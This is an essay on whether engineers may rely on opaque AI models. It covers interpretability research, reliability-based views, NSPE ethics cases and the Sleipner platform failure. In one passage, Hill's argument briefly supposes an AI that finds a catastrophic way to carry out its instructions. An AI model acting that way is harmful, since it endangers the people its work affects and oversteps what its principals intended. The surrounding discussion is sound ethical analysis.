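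Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. But a hospital that used this pattern to decide whom to send home would have taken away the treatment that caused it. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the pattern, since those patients had received the same care. A description of the training data would not have revealed the problem either, because it would have shown that the data included plenty of asthmatics, but not why they survived. In a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana pointed out that the original model is correct for a health insurer and needs repair only before doctors use it to choose treatments.

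The pneumonia study also bears on whether an engineer can get this knowledge from an opaque model. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the asthma rule too, and they knew ways to correct it, such as retraining the network without asthmatic patients. They still decided not to use the network on patients, because they could not tell what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received prompt treatment, and the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

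The premise about opaque models needs a small change, because an engineer can test an opaque model for any fault she thinks of. For example, she could enter a series of increasing depths into the slab model and notice that the strength per unit area never falls. In a readable model, she can also find faults she had not thought to look for, provided she knows the subject. The doctors recognised the asthma rule as dangerous because they knew asthma is a serious condition. An engineer who had never heard of the size effect would read the slab formula and find nothing wrong with it.

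Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on 9,847 of the study's patients and tested it on another 4,352. It gives each characteristic of a patient its own score and adds the scores up:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *p* is the probability of death, β₀ is a baseline, each *f*ⱼ is a curve for one characteristic, such as age, and each *f*ᵢⱼ covers a pair of characteristics, such as age and cancer. Doctors can look at every curve as a graph. The model learned the asthma rule again, but this time an expert could delete or redraw it. It also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that early or aggressive treatment explained these as well. Experts could find these patterns without having to guess them in advance. The model was also slightly more accurate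 than the opaque models they tried, with an AUC of 0.858, against 0.849 for the best opaque model.

The conclusion depends on what it means to rely on a model. If the engineer calculates the slab's strength from Eurocode 2 and uses that figure, she is relying on her own calculation, and the argument gives her no reason to avoid the model. The argument is strongest where nobody can check each output, as with a bridge monitor that runs all night. It assumes that a model's good track record cannot make up for a lack of understanding, which people who put reliability first would deny.

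### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has made the best-known case for using interpretable models where mistakes could seriously harm people. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that developers should build such models from the start instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. She reasons that an explanation cannot match the opaque model everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the opaque model.

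Rudin gives an example from engineering, a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid using inspection reports, repair tickets and cable records that went back to the 1890s. When the researchers ran different algorithms on a fixed set of data, performance differed by at most 1 per cent. They gained far more by looking at what a model had learned, finding errors in the data, correcting them and training again. The most accurate models they found used a small number of meaningful quantities.

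Readable models also make it easier to account for facts that are not in the data. Rudin discusses COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its score does not depend on how serious the current offence is, and she suspects many judges do not know this. A judge who did not know could not tell whether to adjust the score for a grave crime. Similarly, if a lorry hit the footbridge, an engineer who did not know whether the monitor's damage score already reflected the impact could not tell whether to adjust it.

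COMPAS also uses more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, more than half of the forms will contain an error. A model with three rules about age, sex and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

Rudin offers a technical reason to expect that simple, accurate models often exist. When data are limited, many models will come close to the lowest error, and she calls this group the Rashomon set. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to contain a model that people can understand. This does not guarantee that such a model exists, and it may be hard to find even when it does. The argument also seems weaker for tasks with abundant, precise data, where fewer models will come close to the best.

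### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

Critics object that engineers who insist on interpretable models will have to accept less accurate ones. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. For data in tables, such as sensor readings or inspection scores, research up to about 2024 mostly supports her. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven additive models, the pneumonia model's family, with seven commonly used models on twenty data sets. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in 68,500 runs. The review *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on sixteen pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate, but only by a limited amount.

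Since then, developers have produced tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on many tables so that they can make predictions from a new one without separate training. They now lead TabArena, a public benchmark of 51 data sets. The table shows some of the results for 99 methods in *TabAbax* (2026), a technical report on one of these models.

| Method | Type | Elo rating | Improvability |
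|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Opaque foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LimiX-2 | Opaque foundation model | 1,948 | 3.3% |
| XGBoost, tuned | Opaque; combines many decision trees | 1,336 | 18.1% |
| Explainable boosting machine, tuned | Interpretable; additive | 1,220 | 21.2% |
| Random forest, tuned | Opaque; combines many decision trees | 1,138 | 23.4% |
| Linear model, tuned | Interpretable | 949 | 34.6% |

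*TabPFN-3* (2026), a report on another foundation model, explains both measures. Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons, and a 400-point lead means a method should win ten times for every loss. Improvability is how much lower the best method's error is than the given method's, averaged over the data sets. Based on the Elo ratings, XGBoost should beat the explainable boosting machine, a close relative of the pneumonia model, about two times in three. The interpretable model still outranks random forests, which are opaque, but Kumo-Tabular should beat it almost every time.

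The best methods have pulled far ahead only recently. In *TabArena* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark, tuned XGBoost had an improvability of 9.4 per cent, about half its present figure, because the best methods had a smaller lead. Developers of foundation models disagree about which is best. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) ranks a version of its own model first, and *Seldon TFM family* (2026) ranks its own model fourth. Both reports put foundation models at the top, so Rudin's claim holds up well against the opaque models of 2018 but looks doubtful against those of 2026.

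How much accuracy an engineer loses by using an interpretable model also depends on which one they try. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 data sets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, were best at predicting quantities such as strength, and linear models were among the worst. No method was reliably better than the others at sorting cases into two classes, such as sound and defective. An engineer who tried only a linear model might therefore overestimate the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model.

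Developers are also trying to build neural networks that people can understand. *XNNTab* (2025) presents one that matched XGBoost on two of six data sets and did slightly worse on the other four. Making a model interpretable may reduce its performance more on images and other complex data, according to *Transparent AI* (2025). Rudin cites networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of a photograph with typical examples, such as the head of a known species, and are about as accurate as the opaque networks they were based on. An engineer looking for cracks in a culvert would still want to see that result repeated on photographs of culverts.

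Benchmark accuracy is also an imperfect guide to safety. Benchmarks like TabArena mostly test a model on cases similar to those it learned from, so the slab model would have scored very well. But a real gap in accuracy matters for the paramount duty. Suppose an opaque model missed four in every hundred dangerous culverts and the best interpretable model missed six. An engineer who chose the interpretable model would have to believe that reading it would let her prevent enough other failures to make up for the two extra culverts missed in every hundred.

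### What the rule would mean for large language models

A strict reading of the rule would bar every LLM from safety-related work, no matter how well it performed. Critics think this makes the rule too strict, since LLMs can search old reports, draft specifications and write software.

Supporters could accept a ban on LLMs, since LLM output sometimes includes made-up facts and engineers designed safe structures for a long time without it. But engineers would lose a useful tool. For example, using an LLM to search a thousand old inspection reports might reveal the same crack in a dozen similar bridges, a pattern no engineer had time to look for.

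A more promising reply is to apply the rule to what the engineer relies on rather than to the tool that produced it. Suppose an LLM writes a twenty-line program to calculate the shear strength of slabs. The engineer can follow every step and check whether the program includes the size factor, even though she cannot explain why the LLM wrote it that way. The program is itself an interpretable model. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a similar approach for tables, in which a system called GAMformer uses a foundation model to draw the curves of an additive model, which a person can then inspect.

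This reply does not cover every use. If an LLM summarises two hundred inspection reports, an engineer can check each defect in the summary against the original report, but she can find the defects the LLM left out only by reading all the reports herself. The reply also does not cover an LLM inside a product that acts without an engineer's involvement. In both cases, the strict rule would still forbid engineers to rely on the LLM.

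Rudin's own proposals are milder than the British Columbia advisory. She suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, regulators might forbid an opaque model only where an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. Either would allow LLMs for most work with free text, since no interpretable model does it nearly as well. Anyone who adopts her proposal can no longer claim that relying on an opaque model always breaches the engineer's duty, only that engineers should not accept opacity unless the public benefits. This position is easier to defend, because it lets engineers use the best opaque models where they are clearly more accurate and rules them out where they offer no advantage.

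### How much understanding would be enough

Requiring engineers to understand AI completely would be asking too much, since they do not completely understand even concrete. Clayton (2026), in *Exploring the Promise and Potential Pitfalls of AI in Structural Engineering*, compares AI with commercial structural analysis software. Students learn the method behind these programs, although few will write one, and their teachers still expect them to think critically about the results. Clayton adds that licensing boards regularly cite engineers for ethical violations that stem partly from not knowing enough about their design software. The profession therefore already expects engineers to understand their software well enough to judge its results, even if they could not build it.

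Engineers and Geoscientists BC suggests a similar level of understanding elsewhere in its advisory, which tells members to understand how an AI tool "is intended to function" and to stay familiar with it. This requires much less than knowing the reasoning behind each output. It may be too little, since the slab engineer could know that her tool was intended to predict shear strength and still use it on the wrong kind of slab.

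A better test might be whether the engineer can say in advance how the model's output should change as conditions change, and when she would stop trusting it. The slab engineer passes if she expects strength per unit area to fall with depth and checks that the model's predictions do the same. She does not need to know which algorithm the firm used to train it, and a programmer who could explain the algorithm in detail but had never heard of the size effect would fail. By this test, an engineer could understand some opaque models well enough to use them if their makers disclosed the training data and she could run her own trials. She could still miss faults like the asthma rule, which people find only when they can see what the model has learned.

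Interpretable models do not always meet the test either. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, and a doctor could look at a graph of each one. Caruana and colleagues also built a model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They suggest sorting the terms by how much each affects a particular patient, which usually leaves fewer than a hundred that matter. This helps explain one patient's score, but a harmful rule about a rare condition could remain in the model for years before anyone looked at it.

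Rudin describes interpretability as a spectrum. At one end, people can see how all the variables work together. At the other, developers constrain only one aspect of a model, for example by forcing its output to rise whenever a certain input rises. Such a constraint can prevent a known error without making the rest of the model readable, but the developers have to choose the right one. If the firm had required that predicted strength per unit area never rise with depth, the slab model would have met the requirement, because it predicted the same strength per unit area at every depth.

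## The view that proven reliability matters more than explanation

Some people would first ask how often the slab model has been right about slabs like this one. In their view, a tool protects the public by giving correct outputs, and the best evidence that it does so is its performance in fair tests and in use. They welcome an explanation, but they think engineers should not give up accuracy to get one. The philosophers who developed this view write mostly about medicine, so how well it applies to engineering depends partly on how similar the two fields are.

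### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued against a general rule that medical AI must be explainable. A good trial can establish that a treatment works even if the theory behind it is missing or wrong. London gave the examples of aspirin, which doctors prescribed for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and lithium, which they have used to stabilise patients' moods for more than half a century although nobody is certain why it helps.

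Trusting a plausible theory can be dangerous. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers tried to prevent lung cancer in people at high risk by giving them high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They stopped the trial early because more people in this group were developing cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

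London concludes that hospitals should compare an AI system's accuracy with that of the alternatives. If they choose a less accurate system because doctors can follow its reasoning, some patients will suffer from illnesses that the more accurate one would have caught. He considers a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is good evidence of benefits that make up for this harm.

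However, London contrasts structural engineering with medicine. Engineers know fairly completely how loads, materials and shape determine whether a bridge will stand, and they can explain their decisions in those terms. He accepts that explanations can support confidence in a result when people know the causes this well. His argument therefore offers little support for using an opaque model to size a steel beam.

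Other engineering problems are more like medicine. How fast a buried iron pipe corrodes depends on the soil, the water, stray electric currents and the original workmanship, and nobody can calculate it from first principles for a particular street. The alternatives to a model that ranks pipes by their chance of bursting are tables of pipe ages and the hunches of maintenance crews, so London's argument applies almost in full.

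London also disagrees with Caruana about the pneumonia study. He thinks doctors could have used the model to find patients who needed more than standard care, but that using it to decide whom to send home would have been a mistake, since nobody had tested it for that. He would restrict each system to the decisions it has been validated for. He thinks readable models may even encourage the mistake, because people may take a plausible association for a cause.

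But the pneumonia model would have been hard to validate for deciding which patients to send home. More data from the same hospitals would have confirmed the asthma rule, so the fault would have shown up only in a trial where doctors followed the model's advice. Patients might have died in that trial. Engineers face the same difficulty, since they cannot leave a damaged bridge open to test a model's prediction that it is safe.

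### What counts as a record of reliability

A good record could be luck. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, try to say when it is reasonable to trust one. They defend computational reliabilism, according to which people are justified in believing an algorithm's results if the algorithm is a reliable process, one that produces trustworthy results most of the time. Suppose a hospital uses an opaque system to calculate chemotherapy doses. If the system is reliable, the staff may trust a dose without knowing how the system arrived at it. In symbols, the idea is roughly that

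P(next results trustworthy | reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy | unreliable process that has been lucky so far)

This is almost true by definition, so the hard part is telling a reliable process from a lucky one. Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence, which Durán and Formanek had proposed earlier for computer simulations:

- verification and validation, which compare a system's answers with known solutions and with experimental data
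- robustness analysis, which examines whether a result reflects the core features of the model or is an artefact of, for example, a poor simplification
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- expert knowledge, meaning specialists' judgments and evaluations.

A firm that grades culverts with AI could gather all four kinds of evidence. It could compare the AI's grades with those of a crew that went inside the culverts, and run the AI again on darker or blurred copies of the same photographs. It could ask other firms how the tool has worked for them, and have drainage engineers study the cases where the AI and the crew disagreed most.

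The list still relies partly on understanding. An oncologist who accepts a dose because it fits what she knows about the drug is using her understanding of medicine, though not of the algorithm. Durán and Jongsma also suggest adding transparency as an indicator. They call it necessary at one point but say elsewhere that their account does not require it. In a 2025 chapter, Durán extended the account to algorithms across the sciences and again argued that the justification for an output can come from outside the algorithm. In this version, reliability depends on how people specify, code, use and maintain the algorithm.

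Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations can do the same job. A doctor who looks at a heatmap of an X-ray has to trust the program that drew it, and that program may be as opaque as the one it is meant to explain. This is a serious problem for after-the-fact explanations but not for Rudin's proposal, because a short list of rules needs no second program to explain it.

They also don't think that a reliable result settles what to do. Suppose an algorithm reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor might give antibiotics at once, while another might wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects, though both are trying to put safety first. Similarly, a reliable monitor might show an 8 per cent chance that a footbridge is damaged, but the town would still have to decide whether to close it.

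In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear, and they discuss the gap between justified belief and justified action. In engineering, this gap can be wide. A loose connection and a corroded beam might produce the same warning, but a crew can tighten the connection in an hour, while the beam may require closing the bridge for months. The engineer has good reason to believe the warning in both cases, but she needs to know more about its cause to act on it sensibly.

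### Whether explanation is a means to other ends

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that opaque models are less of a problem than most people think. She holds that "interpretability" and similar words have no precise meaning when applied to algorithms. More importantly, people usually want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. If they treat the lack of interpretability as the problem itself, they overlook other ways to achieve those goals. For example, an employer could compare a hiring algorithm's decisions with the applicants' qualifications and find that it rejects too many qualified women, without following its calculations.

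An engineer can ask whether she needs an explanation for each of her purposes. An independent check may catch a wrong output better than an explanation would. She can learn where a tool fails by testing it across a range of conditions, and a record of who approved what will help investigators after an accident. Grote takes a similar approach to medical AI in *The Allure of Simplicity*. He considers opacity a problem insofar as it may prevent a model from working beyond its original setting or stop clinicians and machines from making good decisions together.

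Krishnan's argument works best for faults that people have already thought of, such as bias against women, which an employer can test for. Krishnan's substitutes for explanation are less effective against faults that nobody has thought of. Caruana and colleagues rejected their neural network because it might contain such faults.

### Formulas and software that engineers already trust

Supporters of the reliability view can also point to what engineers already do. For more than a century, engineers have sized water mains with the Hazen–Williams formula:

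*v* = 0.849 *C* *R*^0.63 *S*^0.54

Here *v* is the speed of the water in metres per second, *C* describes the smoothness of the pipe, *R* is a quarter of the diameter in metres when the pipe is full, and *S* is the head (a measure of the water's energy) lost per metre of pipe. Hazen and Williams chose the powers 0.63 and 0.54 to fit measurements, and no theory predicted them. The formula works well for water at ordinary temperatures but not for oil. Engineers who use it within those limits rely on its record of accuracy.

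This example supports London's claim that people can safely use a result without a theory of why it holds, but it doesn't support using a model whose calculation nobody can follow. An engineer who knows nothing about turbulence can see from the formula that doubling *S* raises the speed by about 45 per cent, whatever the diameter, and that a tiny change in the pipe will never make the speed jump suddenly. The formula is an interpretable model, even though nobody derived it from theory. A neural network fitted to the same measurements might be more accurate, but the engineer would have to test it to learn whether its predictions changed as smoothly.

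Safety factors offer another comparison, because engineers use them to allow for what they do not know. Suppose testers load 200 slabs until they fail and divide each slab's strength by an opaque model's prediction. If the ratios follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1.02 and a standard deviation of 0.12, about 95 per cent of similar slabs will reach at least

1.02 − 1.645 × 0.12 ≈ 0.82

of the predicted strength. An engineer could therefore design for 82 per cent of the prediction and then apply her usual safety factor. She would not need to know how the model works, but the allowance covers only the kinds of error that occurred in the tests. The thick foundation slab described earlier would have reached only about 74 per cent of its predicted strength, and tests on thin slabs would not have warned her.

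Commercial structural analysis programs are the closest parallel to AI, since their users rely on code they never see. Those who want engineers to understand their AI reply that these programs solve known equations of mechanics, and that their makers publish test results on problems with known answers. The second point does not distinguish the programs from AI, because an AI company could publish test results too.

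If a program based on known mechanics gives correct answers for a varied set of beams and frames, an engineer has good reason to trust it on a new building, because the same equations apply. She can also check its results for any structure at rest, for example by confirming that the upward forces at the supports equal the total downward load. If a neural network has only learned from past buildings, its success with them is much weaker evidence that it will be right about a new kind of building. Its makers would have to test it over the whole range of intended use, while the makers of the mechanics-based program can rely on the equations for much of the range between tests.

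The difference is smaller for some tools. Engineers sometimes train a neural network to imitate an analysis program so they can compare thousands of designs quickly. They can then run the original program on the design they choose, so an error in the network may make them miss a better design but need not endanger anyone. Analysis programs also contain parts that rest on fitted data, such as models of how soil deforms, which mechanics alone cannot guarantee. And trusted software has contributed to serious accidents, so engineers' habit of relying on code they haven't seen does not prove that doing so is safe. The reply therefore refutes the claim that AI is just another program, but it does not rule out opaque models that people have tested thoroughly within a narrow range.

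### Whether critics hold AI to a double standard

Human experts are opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that many proposals for explainable AI demand more than people can provide. A lender may say he refused a loan because the applicant's income was too low, when the real influence was the applicant's untidy beard. People are often wrong about their own motives, and they invent reasons afterwards without noticing. Yet we usually accept a few sentences naming the main factors behind a person's decision.

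Zerilli and colleagues think AI systems should give explanations of the same kind. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, in which we explain a thing's behaviour as if it had beliefs and aims, without describing its inner machinery. For example, an insurer's algorithm might report that a driver's age and frequent night trips raised his predicted risk of an accident. That would usually be more useful to him than a description of what they call the system's "architectural innards".

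This argument is stronger for some engineering tasks than for others. When an engineer designs a truss, her colleagues ask for calculations, which anyone competent can check without knowing how she arrived at the design. An AI system that produced equally good calculations would meet the same standard, but one that produced only a score would not. The charge of a double standard is harder to answer when an experienced inspector says that a weld "looks wrong", because the inspector may give no more explanation than an image-recognition program does.

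Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, does not dispute that opaque AI may be as transparent as people are, but he argues that human opacity is safer because it varies little between people and changes slowly. AI systems differ in their data, design and goals, and they develop quickly. His most dramatic example is an AI that finds a catastrophic way to carry out its instructions, but he also worries about new and better-hidden forms of discrimination. In engineering, supervisors know that tired inspectors miss cracks and can shorten their shifts, but they might not know that a program misses every crack in photographs from a new camera.

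Hill concludes that AI should be more transparent than people. But he accepts that it might not need to be if there were only one kind of opaque AI, it changed slowly, and people had observed it for long enough to predict it. A supporter of proven reliability could agree and ask engineers to use a fixed version of a tool with a long record. They would then disagree about whether anyone can gather a good enough record before the tool changes.

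Günther and Kasirzadeh defended a double standard in 2022, arguing that people should by default require more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers. People can inspect and change an algorithm more easily than a brain, they argue, and so bear more responsibility for what it does. They use the example of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and an automatic system pushed it down. To prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor, which they could not have learned from a statement that the system "believed" the nose was too high.

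They add that some neural networks may have no "reasons" for their outputs. A network that recognises dogs might rely on an arithmetical combination of pixel colours that corresponds to nothing a person could name. If so, the kind of explanation Zerilli and colleagues recommend may not be possible for that network.

The crash is good evidence that engineers sometimes need to know how a system works inside, but it is weaker evidence against opaque AI, because the aircraft's software was not a neural network and people could have read its design. Testers could also have exposed the weakness by feeding the system false sensor readings, though they would have had more reason to try that test if they had known how much depended on one sensor. Günther and Kasirzadeh also accept that other considerations can override the higher standard, for example if the standard would keep a powerful tool out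 of a field where it could do great good.

### What would take the place of explanation

Supporters of this view want engineers to have more evidence than past success before they trust an AI system. London compares AI systems with drugs, which doctors prescribe for particular conditions. A system's makers would state what it is for, and people would avoid using it for anything else until someone had tested it for that purpose. Developers would also look for the circumstances in which it stops working. The maker of a footbridge monitor might declare it suitable for steel bridges with spans of 15 to 40 metres, at temperatures between −10 and 35 °C, provided nobody has repaved the deck since installation.

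The next step would be testing on data from several places that reflect the variety of real conditions. London also wants trials that compare a medical system with existing care and measure results that matter to patients. For the culvert program, engineers would count how many dangerous culverts each method found in time for repair, which matters more than how often the program agreed with an inspector about a photograph. The testers should not profit from sales of the program. Deciding how many culverts they need to examine would be difficult, especially if failures are rare.

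Performance can also get worse after a successful trial, so someone has to keep monitoring it, which takes more work than it may seem. Suppose 3 per cent of culverts are dangerous, and the program misses 4 per cent of those. Of every thousand culverts it passes as sound, about one will be dangerous. If a new camera makes the program miss three times as many, the figure rises to nearly four. An engineer who rechecked a hundred passed culverts each month would probably find no dangerous ones either way, and it could take her years to notice the change. She might notice sooner by comparing the new photographs with those from the original tests.

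Finally, the firm must be willing to withdraw the tool, and should decide in advance what would make it do so. It also needs to keep a workable alternative, because a firm that has dismissed its culvert inspectors will find it hard to switch off the program that replaced them. Durán and Jongsma recognise that a health service could likewise become less resilient if it handed decisions to even a reliable algorithm and stopped training its staff properly.

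These conditions would exclude many uses of AI that engineers might expect this view to allow. A general-purpose chatbot has no narrow range of use, and its provider may replace the model before anyone finishes testing it. An engineer who asks it to size a retaining wall would need evidence that the version she is using does this reliably, because success in other tasks does not show that.

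## The view that an accountable engineer must check the work

An engineer who has no such evidence about a chatbot could still use it to size the retaining wall if she then checked the wall herself. Many engineers think the public's best protection is a competent person who directs the work, checks it and answers for it, and that she needs to understand the wall much better than she understands the software. Most of the professional bodies tend toward this view. PEGNL, for example, requires a stricter review of the output of tools that nobody can inspect.

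A supervisor already checks a junior colleague's drawings in this way, and she can do the same with an AI tool's. If a drawing shows too little steel, she can find the error whether it came from poor training data, a typing slip or a misread soil report. She is also checking the wall she is about to build, rather than relying on the tool's record with other walls. But the check has to be good enough to find the error, and she needs the time, skill and authority to act on it.

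### NSPE's Case 24-2

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review applies the society's code to real or hypothetical cases and publishes its opinions as guidance. Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, concerns an environmental engineer with strong technical skills but less confidence as a writer. A client wanted a report on an organic contaminant of growing concern, with an analysis of groundwater data from a site the engineer had observed for over a year. The client also wanted plans and specifications for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure. The mentor who used to review the engineer's drafts had recently retired.

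The engineer entered the client's information into AI software and used a few further prompts to produce a first draft of the report. The engineer then checked the draft closely, comparing key facts with professional journal articles and searching online to make sure the wording did not match existing text. For the plans, the engineer used an AI drafting tool that was new to the market and unfamiliar to the engineer, gave the result a cursory review and adjusted some elements to suit the site. The engineer did not tell the client about either tool.

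The client was satisfied with the report apart from minor edits, but said it read as if two people had written it. The client noticed much more serious problems in the plans, which had misaligned dimensions and lacked key safety features that local regulations required.

The board found the engineer's use of AI for the report partly ethical. The engineer was competent and had verified the text, but had uploaded the client's private information without permission and left out necessary technical citations. The board found that using AI to draft the plans was not unethical in itself, but that the engineer acted unethically by failing to keep responsible charge of the tool and its output before sealing the plans. It also found that the engineer had no duty to tell the client about the use of AI unless the contract required it.

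The engineer knew little about either tool, yet the board accepted the technical content of the report and condemned the plans. The main difference was how well the engineer had checked each document. An explanation of the drafting tool's reasoning would probably not have helped much, because the worst fault was an omission. The engineer could have found it by checking the drawings against the local regulations, clause by clause.

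The board expects an engineer to set guidelines and constraints for the solution, as she would for an intern, then to challenge and understand "the resulting outputs". Because this requirement applies to outputs, if the plans show a valve beside a pump, she must know why the pump needs a valve there, but she need not know why the software drew one.

The board also quoted NSPE's position that reviewing finished drawings is not responsible charge. Applied strictly, this would rule out the common practice of asking an AI for a complete design and then checking it. The board was less strict about the report, even though the engineer had also reviewed it after the AI drafted it. It may have thought that gathering the material and refining the prompts counted as taking part in the work. To be sure of complying, an engineer would settle the loads, constraints and general arrangement herself before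 using the AI.

The board's discussion and conclusion differ on disclosure. In the discussion, the board says that AI "fundamentally shaped" both documents, which warranted disclosure under the rule that engineers give credit where it is due. In the conclusion, it compares AI to other design software, which engineers have no duty to mention, and only advises them to consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role. An engineer could therefore cite the opinion for or against a duty to disclose. Disclosure matters for safety as well as honesty, because a client who knows that an unfamiliar tool drew the plans has a reason to check them more closely.

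### The earlier cases behind it

The board had faced similar questions about older software in 1990. In NSPE's *Use Of Cadd System* (Case 90-6), it decided that engineers could seal documents prepared with computer-aided drafting and design, whether they did the work themselves or directed others. It warned that such a system could become "a crutch or substitute for judgement", a passage it later quoted in Case 24-2. It also warned that engineers may be tempted to adopt a solution they neither prepared nor fully understand because the system has worked well before.

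Case 90-6 also dealt with how closely an engineer must check the work. In Case 86-2, the chief engineer of a large firm had sealed plans without reviewing them in detail because the firm had too many projects under way. He trusted his staff, helped set the design requirements and answered technical questions. The board ruled that sealing the plans was unethical. It read "direction and control" so literally that an engineer would have had to do all the work on the plans himself before sealing them. Many engineers objected, and in 1990 the board relented and said he could seal plans that others had prepared if he checked them "in some detail".

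The board reasoned that the code must reflect prevailing practice and not set an impossible standard. That is sensible when prevailing practice is safe. But AI can produce plans much faster than the chief engineer's staff could. If engineers respond by checking each plan less, the same reasoning would let the board accept the lighter checks even if no one had shown that they protect the public.

NSPE's Case 98-3, *Use of CD-ROM for Highway Design* (1998), concerned a chemical engineer who could not have checked the work. He received an advertisement for a disc that would let him design a highway by pointing and clicking, even if he had never designed one. He ordered it and began offering design and construction services. The board found this unethical and compared it to certifying one's own competence through a diploma mill. It added that technology must never replace engineering judgment,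 though it did not reject technology as such. Case 24-2 repeats that principle but distinguishes the two engineers, because the environmental engineer had the competence to review the plans and didn't use it.

An engineer who is competent and has reviewed the work may still be wrong to seal it. In NSPE's *Responsible Charge and Sealing Drawings* (Case 20-2), a public agency chose the repair method for each segment of its underground utility lines, and a consulting firm drew the plans to the agency's instructions. The agency then asked the firm's engineer to seal them. He was qualified to design the repairs and had reviewed the drawings, but he had made none of the design decisions and had never received the data on the condition of the lines. NSPE's board said it would be unethical for him to seal the drawings. An engineer would be in much the same position if an AI system chose the repair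 methods from data she had never seen.

### Answering for the decisions

Under a rule that the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors applies to AI, an engineer must be able to answer questions about the decisions to show that she was in charge. According to the text on Justia, a legal website, her answers must be detailed enough to show that she knows the work, and it is up to her to prove responsible charge.

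Suppose an investigator asks the designer of the retaining wall why its base is 2.4 metres wide. "The program chose it" would not be an adequate answer. She could reply that a narrower base would let the wall slide when the clay behind it is wet, and show the calculation. That would be a good answer even if the AI had arrived at 2.4 metres in a quite different way, because the rule requires reasons that justify the decision, and she can supply those herself.

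Until 2024, North Carolina's engineers could take responsible charge only of their own employees' work. Tripp (2024), in *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge*, explains that they may now take charge of work by subcontractors and other outsiders if they control it and keep records to prove it. He also repeats a former board member's ten-question test of responsible charge. Some of the questions apply well to AI, such as whether the engineer can require changes and whether she spent enough time during the work to understand its details, but others apply poorly, such as whether she trained the individuals who did the work.

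One question is whether the engineer is familiar with those individuals' capabilities and methods. If the board asked the same about software, she would have to know at least what the tool does badly. She could get help finding this out. In NCBELS's *NC Bulletin Fall 2025* (2025), Brenda Moore, then the board's chair, suggested that engineers in responsible charge work with people who know AI software to develop ways of reviewing and validating its outputs.

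### The Sleipner A platform

Two structural failures show how checking can go wrong even among experienced engineers. In both, engineers trusted a badly mistaken computer analysis that did not use AI.

Sleipner A was a gas platform that Norwegian Contractors was building for Statoil, Norway's state oil company. On 23 August 1991, crews were lowering its floating concrete base, 110 metres high, deeper into a fjord near Stavanger so that they could float the deck over it. A wall gave way, and water rushed in faster than the pumps could remove it. All 22 people on board escaped, but the structure sank and imploded. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, put the total loss at about $700 million.

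The base was a cluster of 24 hollow cells, with small triangular gaps called tricells where their walls met. The tricells were open at the top, so they filled with seawater, which pushed hard against their walls. The designers calculated the forces with finite element analysis, which divides a structure into many small blocks (23,000 in this case, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss*). The blocks around the tricells were too few and too distorted to give accurate results, and the program underestimated the shear force on the walls. The underestimate was about 43 per cent according to Wackers (2004), in *Resonating Cultures*, and 47 per cent according to a text based on a report by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, so the true force was between 1.75 and 1.9 times the calculated one.

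The designers also overestimated the strength of the walls. Their formula, from the Norwegian concrete code, predicted that the wall would fail under 120 metres of water, but it failed under about 65. It needed to withstand 105 metres to have the intended safety factor of 1.5. Because of the two errors, the designers left out stirrups, the steel links that resist shear, in the part of the wall that failed. Collins and colleagues calculated that stirrups there would have let the wall resist about 20 metres more, enough to survive the operation, which required about 70, though without the proper safety margin. Full-scale tests on eight sections confirmed the cause, according to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018).

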